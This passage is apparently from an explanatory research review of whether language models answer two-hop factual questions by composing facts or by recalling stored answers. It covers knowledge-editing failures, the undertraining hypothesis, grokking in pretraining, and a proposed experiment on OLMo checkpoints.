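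Even the filtered test doesn't exclude every direct route. One of its example questions asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the director on this kind of question. The reported accuracies are therefore upper limits on how often these models answered by composing facts.

Larger models do somewhat better on two-hop questions, with diminishing returns. On four selected tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it gets both single steps right. The gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% in the one with 405 billion, but didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Venuto and Venuto cite evidence that signs of the first hop become stronger in larger models while the second hop hardly improves.

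Letting a model write out intermediate steps helps more reliably. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to show what caused the difference. These figures are from 2025, and the newer results in the table cover only open models answering without written reasoning.

Pretrained models don't always follow a chain of facts given in the prompt either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who among three other people was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. Smaller or less trained models therefore may not match the perfect two-hop scores in the Wikidata test.

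### What happens when someone edits a fact?

Developers sometimes want to change one fact in a trained model without retraining it. If the model answers two-hop questions by composing facts, changing one of those facts should also change every answer that depends on it. A model that uses a direct route would keep giving the old answer. For example, a model edited to treat a woman as a citizen of Japan may still name her former country's head of state when asked who leads her country.

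Shi found that this kind of failure is common. After fine-tuning on a new fact, three open models could state it 97% to 100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of the 213 two-hop questions that used the new fact as their first step. Before fine-tuning, they had answered 51% to 54% of the original versions of those questions.

Shi argues that the old answers come from an outdated bridge entity, though a leftover direct route could also explain them. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output the word "Japan", but the second hop needs a vector for Japan in the middle layers, at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at that position was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions after fine-tuning. The model would then compose facts correctly but start the second hop from the old country, which would produce the old answer.

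To test this, Shi replaced the vector at the bridge position with the one that the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name. On questions phrased as unfinished sentences, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from at most 28% to about 55%, slightly above the unedited model's 51% on its own facts. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one didn't help. The replacement also worked in models without fine-tuning, with accuracies of 57% to 68%. Those models still had all their original stored answers, so any direct routes to the old answers were usually too weak to outweigh the new bridge entity.

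Many errors also can't come from a stored old answer, because in 25% to 56% of their errors on these questions, the fine-tuned models answered with the bridge entity, such as naming Japan as the head of state.

This is good evidence that an outdated bridge entity causes many of the failures, but it doesn't rule out direct routes. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, and as in the California example, a direct route can keep adding to the old answer's logit after another answer overtakes it. Even after the replacement, the unedited models got a third or more of the questions wrong. Some of these errors may come from missing facts and others from stored answers. Comparing the old answer's logit before and after the replacement would help separate these causes.

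Other evidence suggests that some direct routes survive changes to a single fact. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

The distinction matters when correcting a model. Shi developed a training method that also moves the bridge position's vector toward the new entity, and accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original facts. That method corrects the compositional route. If a model has also stored the old answer to a particular two-hop question, correcting the bridge entity may outweigh that answer without deleting it, and a developer would have to find and change it separately to remove it.

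## Does pretraining end before one route replaces the other?

In the small networks that learned to chain facts, the compositional route often took over long after the network had fitted its training questions. Pretraining might stop too early for that to happen with rare combinations of facts. The undertraining hypothesis says that a language model then keeps both routes, for three reasons:

1. A rare combination gives the compositional route little practice.
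2. The model stores some of the answers directly.
3. Training ends before either route has displaced the other, so both contribute to the answer.

The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Small networks | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Little practice leaves composing weak | good: accuracy was higher for facts that training used more often as second hops | indirect: success depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity |
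| The model stores some answers directly | good: answers became readable before the bridge entity was clear | some, but mainly for common pairs |
| Training ends with both routes active on one question | not shown for rare combinations | none |

### Two kinds of rarity

A combination of two facts can be rare in the training data even when the second fact is common. Few texts would require a model to go from Marfa, a small town in Texas, to Austin, but texts about Dallas, Houston and other cities have trained the step from Texas to Austin many times. If the compositional route already gives Austin a probability of 99%, a passage about Marfa produces only 1% of the full training signal on Austin's logit, so training puts little pressure on the model to store a direct link.

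Let *n* be the number of times the training text requires a particular combination of two facts, and *m* the number of times it requires the second fact as a second hop after any first fact. Every use of the combination also uses its second fact this way, so *m* is at least *n*. For Marfa, *n* is tiny and *m* is large, so the network should produce the answer almost entirely by composing the two facts.

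At the other extreme, suppose the second fact follows only one first fact, so *m* equals *n*. Both routes get the same practice, but composing no longer saves storage, because the model needs one extra item whether it stores the two-hop answer or a second copy of the second fact. Circuit efficiency then gives little reason to expect training to replace the direct route, however long it continues. The undertraining hypothesis is most plausible between these extremes, for example when *n* is 5 and *m* is 30. Composing would eventually save storage, but 30 uses may be too few for the model to learn it well.

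Yang and colleagues provide evidence that the two counts diverge. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion public documents, so *n* should be close to zero. They then scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both single facts, leaving out answers it could guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two commercial models from 2024, answered 82.6% and 84.5% of the questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country. When it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in her birth year", they answered 6.7% and 5.7% correctly.

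A model can therefore compose a combination it has probably never read. The researchers speculate that pretraining text combines facts about countries more often, which would mean a larger *m*. They had no counts to check this and call it an untested hypothesis.

### How pretraining differs from the small experiments

The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied saw every training sum about 10,000 times before it generalized. A language model usually reads its training text about once, but facts recur in different passages, so the number of appearances matters more than the number of passes through the text. If a model needed 20 appearances to store a combination and 50 times as many to switch to the compositional route, it would have to see that combination 1,000 times before switching. Few rare combinations would appear that often, although training on other combinations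 also strengthens the compositional route.

A language model gets much more of that help from elsewhere than the small networks did, because far more tasks share its weights. Unrelated text could train the attention heads that carry a bridge entity to the last token, so the model would only have to learn the second copy of the fact. Such text could also interfere by overwriting a stored answer.

Wang and colleagues drew their two-hop questions at random from one collection, so most of the questions became answerable at around the same time. Real text repeats some facts thousands of times more often than others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared fact frequency with recall in six checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OLMo, an open language model. From early in training, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts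 correctly, and this relation grew stronger as training continued. The study covered only single facts, but it suggests that longer training doesn't quickly even out such differences.

Weight decay creates a problem for the hypothesis because it shrinks the weights at every step, while a rare combination provides a training signal only when it appears. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the usual implementation would shrink a weight by 0.003% per step, so a weight that receives no other updates would halve about every 23,000 steps. Over 557,000 steps, the length of the OLMo 7B run that Yang and colleagues examined, it would halve 24 times. Real learning rates vary during training, but the effect would still be large. A rare answer stored in weights with no other use could fade even if the compositional route never replaced it. It is more likely to survive in weights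 that other tasks keep large.

Weight decay may also influence which route a network learns in the first place. When Lin and colleagues trained small transformers with the identity bridge, stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the accuracy lost as the number of relations grew. These changes also brought the vector for a first hop, such as "Dallas, state", closer to the vector for the bridge entity itself, so the networks appeared to rely less on the direct shortcut that Lin and colleagues identified.

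### Delayed generalization in a language model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the most direct search for grokking in pretraining. It examines ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

The researchers took 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples in each of four areas: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and questions about specialist subjects. They counted a training sample as memorized from the checkpoint where its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

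The model memorized different samples at different times, and the whole network did not generalize all at once. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized enough of the related data. It had to memorize more samples for mathematics and code than for the other two areas.

To look for smaller transitions, Li and colleagues grouped training samples by when the model memorized them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct. They then paired training and test groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for data memorized later.

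The sharp rises in accuracy result partly from this grouping, because any set of questions chosen because the answers became reliable at a certain checkpoint will show a rise there. The delays are more informative, but they depend on how well the training samples match the test questions.

After samples counted as memorized, the sequences of experts that processed them also became more alike. This suggests that the model came to share more computation across samples even though the loss had hardly changed.

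These findings fit the undertraining hypothesis. If different data go through the transition at different times, and the late ones take longest, some may still be partway through when training ends. But "memorized" here means only that the loss was low, and a rule could produce low loss as easily as a stored answer could. In a single pass, a sample can even meet the criterion before the model has trained on it. The experiment also didn't separate rare combinations from common ones, measure either route on two-hop questions, or test whether stored answers disappeared.

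In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) separated seen from unseen material more directly. They took pairs of sentences that test a grammatical contrast and divided them by whether the critical phrase had appeared in a given stretch of the training text. For five grammatical phenomena, the model generalized to the unseen phrases only after a delay. The same division would work for combinations of facts, but grammatical patterns recur far more often than most facts, so the delay for facts may be a different length.

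Large models may also begin to generalize without a long delay after memorizing, so there may be no such delay for the end of pretraining to interrupt. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that demonstrations of grokking typically use small algorithmic datasets, whereas large models usually improve on training and test data together. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, says that language models often acquire this ability suddenly, but the studies it cites include those by Wang, Ye and Abramov, who trained small transformers from scratch. Even in such networks, the delay almost vanished when the training set contained enough combinations.

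### Other reasons to keep both routes

If direct routes form mainly where text often pairs a subject with the final answer, the common pairs should be the ones with both routes. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 chains of two to four facts and counted how often the first subject and the final answer appeared together in Wikipedia and in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, a public training corpus. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the ends of a chain about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, appeared together there 35,435 times.

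Ju and colleagues then identified the neurons that most affected GPT-J's correct answers. If the model answers by combining single facts, the neurons that matter for those facts should also matter for the full question. The overlap was 3.4% for pairs that appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% for more frequent pairs. When the model reasoned step by step, the figures were 3.6% and 3.5%. The lower overlap for frequent pairs without step-by-step reasoning suggests more direct recall, but the difference is small, and in all four cases most of the neurons did not overlap.

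Their experiments with edited facts give stronger support. Across two models and three editing methods, 15% to 24% of the chains had at least one failure that the researchers attributed to a direct association. The subject and answer in these chains usually appeared together more often than in other chains. Erasing neurons linked to associations within frequent pairs reduced these failures. But frequent pairs also tend to involve well-known facts, so the counts don't isolate the effect of appearing together.

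Frequent pairings don't always help the model compose. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models fine-tuned on narrative text could answer simple questions about the facts in it but did poorly on two-hop questions. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly learned which words appear together. A common combination could therefore have a strong direct route and a weak compositional one.

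Embedding geometry may also explain the choice of route, because a direct mapping is easy when one shift takes most subjects to their answers. Frequency in the training data may itself produce geometry that makes direct mapping easier. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, to see when a linear map could take subjects to their objects. If a relation's subjects and objects appeared together often enough on average, a good map was likely to exist even early in training. The study covered only single relations, though, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found that linear maps were worse than simple shifts at predicting the choice of route.

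Direct associations may also form without any text that pairs the subject with the answer. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then used prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking in which city a novel, rather than its author, "was born". For two-hop questions that the models answered correctly after fine-tuning, the prompt without "author" also made the right city more likely. This doesn't prove there is a direct route, because the models might have filled in the missing author internally. But if they didn't, counting how often the subject and answer appear together in the training text would miss some direct associations.

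A third possibility is that training puts little pressure on the network to remove either route. Both lower the loss, and in theory a less efficient circuit can survive weight decay in some networks. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that redundancy is common even for single facts. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and asked for each one in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model retrieved each fact from one shared store, a fact it could already produce in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. That prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-weight model.

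In finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, the researchers searched for neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For a representative set of facts, disabling these components lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format. The tests also included two-hop questions that used a fact as the first or second step. The method looks for separate components for each format, so it doesn't rule out others that all the formats share.

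Elhelo and colleagues found that the particular pairing of fact and format mattered more for retrieval as training continued, and explained 23% of the variation in the final model. If such separate storage were a temporary stage, one might expect the format to matter less over time, so the finding fits weak pressure to remove it better than a replacement that is still under way. But they left two-hop questions out of the checkpoint analysis because bridge entities complicate it, so we don't know whether the two routes follow the same trend.

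Limited capacity could also leave a mixture. Storing a frequent answer lowers the total loss more than storing a rare one, so a model short of space should store direct answers for the most frequent combinations and compose the rest where it can. But capacity doesn't explain every failure to compose. Karmim and colleagues tried models with up to 774 million weights, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest on people whose facts had never appeared in combinations. They also argue that undertraining wasn't the cause, and more passes over the same text would not have supplied any combinations of those people's facts.

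### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in their predictions about the direct route's contribution to the logit. The table covers cases where the model has learned both single facts.

| Explanation | As the combination becomes more frequent | As training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | rises, then falls once composing has had enough practice | rises, then falls, with common combinations changing first |
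| Frequent co-occurrence | keeps rising or levels off | rises, then levels off |
| Embedding geometry | changes little among questions with equally convenient geometry | appears when the geometry forms, then stays |
| Little pressure for removal | rises until the answer is nearly certain, then levels off | doesn't fall much |
| Limited capacity | is largest for frequent combinations | falls first for rare combinations, and less in larger models |

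The rise and fall under undertraining follows from *n* and *m*. The network stores no separate answer for a combination it never sees, but it can store one after a few appearances, while it is still weak at composing. If more appearances come with more practice of the second fact in other combinations, composing becomes the more efficient way to produce the answer. Longer training should therefore move the peak toward rarer combinations.

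A single checkpoint could easily mislead. If composing were weak everywhere, the direct contribution would rise with frequency, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts. The result from Ju and colleagues suggests that the direct route is stronger for common pairs. This is some evidence against the undertraining hypothesis, but we can't tell from one finished model whether longer training would reverse the pattern.

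Some of the explanations can also be true at the same time. Frequent co-occurrence explains how a direct route forms, and weak pressure to remove it explains why it stays.

### Checkpoint evidence on two-hop questions

Yang and colleagues came closest to following the two routes through pretraining. OLMo's developers released 557 checkpoints of the 7B model and the text used at each step. This let the researchers select questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence, without estimating this from other documents. They also excluded questions that the model might have answered by guessing at any checkpoint.

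In 110 of the remaining cases, the model answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point. In 13 of those (12%), it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning both facts. We would expect this order if the model composed the two facts, and a memorized answer is unlikely because there were no shared sequences.

But the researchers tracked answers, not internal routes. They also excluded every pair that appeared together, which removed the cases where a stored answer might compete with the compositional route. They acknowledge that thirteen successes are too few to relate to frequency.

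Ju and colleagues counted pairs but examined finished models. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the compositional route, including in finished OLMo models, but didn't relate them to training counts or checkpoints. None of these studies measures both routes against frequency over time, and apparently no other published study does.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could start from an OLMo checkpoint and continue pretraining on ordinary text mixed with invented facts. Every atomic fact would appear equally often. They would vary *n*, the number of times each combination appears, from zero to perhaps 1,000. They would vary *m* separately by using the second fact in other combinations. The passages about combinations should leave out the bridge entity, as the more successful ones in Karmim's experiment did.

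At regular checkpoints, the researchers would measure the compositional route by swapping in another bridge entity and recording how much the new answer's logit rises. They would measure the other routes with the edit suggested for the Dallas question, changing the subject while keeping the original bridge vector fixed.

The second edit may be imperfect, so its effect on trained combinations needs to be compared with its effect on combinations that have the same bridge entity and answer but never appeared in training. Any extra drop in the original answer's logit for the trained combinations would come from stored answers.

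The researchers would then train for several times as long, with the combinations appearing at the same rates. If undertraining explains the mixture, the stored contribution should shrink as the compositional one grows, starting with combinations whose second facts get the most practice. If both contributions remain, undertraining wasn't the cause. Repeating the runs with different weight decay would test the effect of pressure to remove the stored route, and changing the model size would test the role of capacity.

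Another group of combinations should stop appearing partway through pretraining. If their stored answers fade as fast as the others, forgetting alone could explain the decline. The learning rate also needs to stay the same across the comparisons. Developers usually lower it late in pretraining, so a route could stop changing because every weight had nearly stopped changing.

Experiments with invented facts would show whether undertraining can preserve both routes, but not how often it does so in practice. Measuring that would require estimating *n* and *m* for real facts in OLMo's training text. *m* would be harder to estimate, because a passage can use a fact as a second hop without naming the bridge entity. If few real combinations have a small *n* and a moderately larger *m*, the hypothesis could be correct and still explain very little of what language models do.
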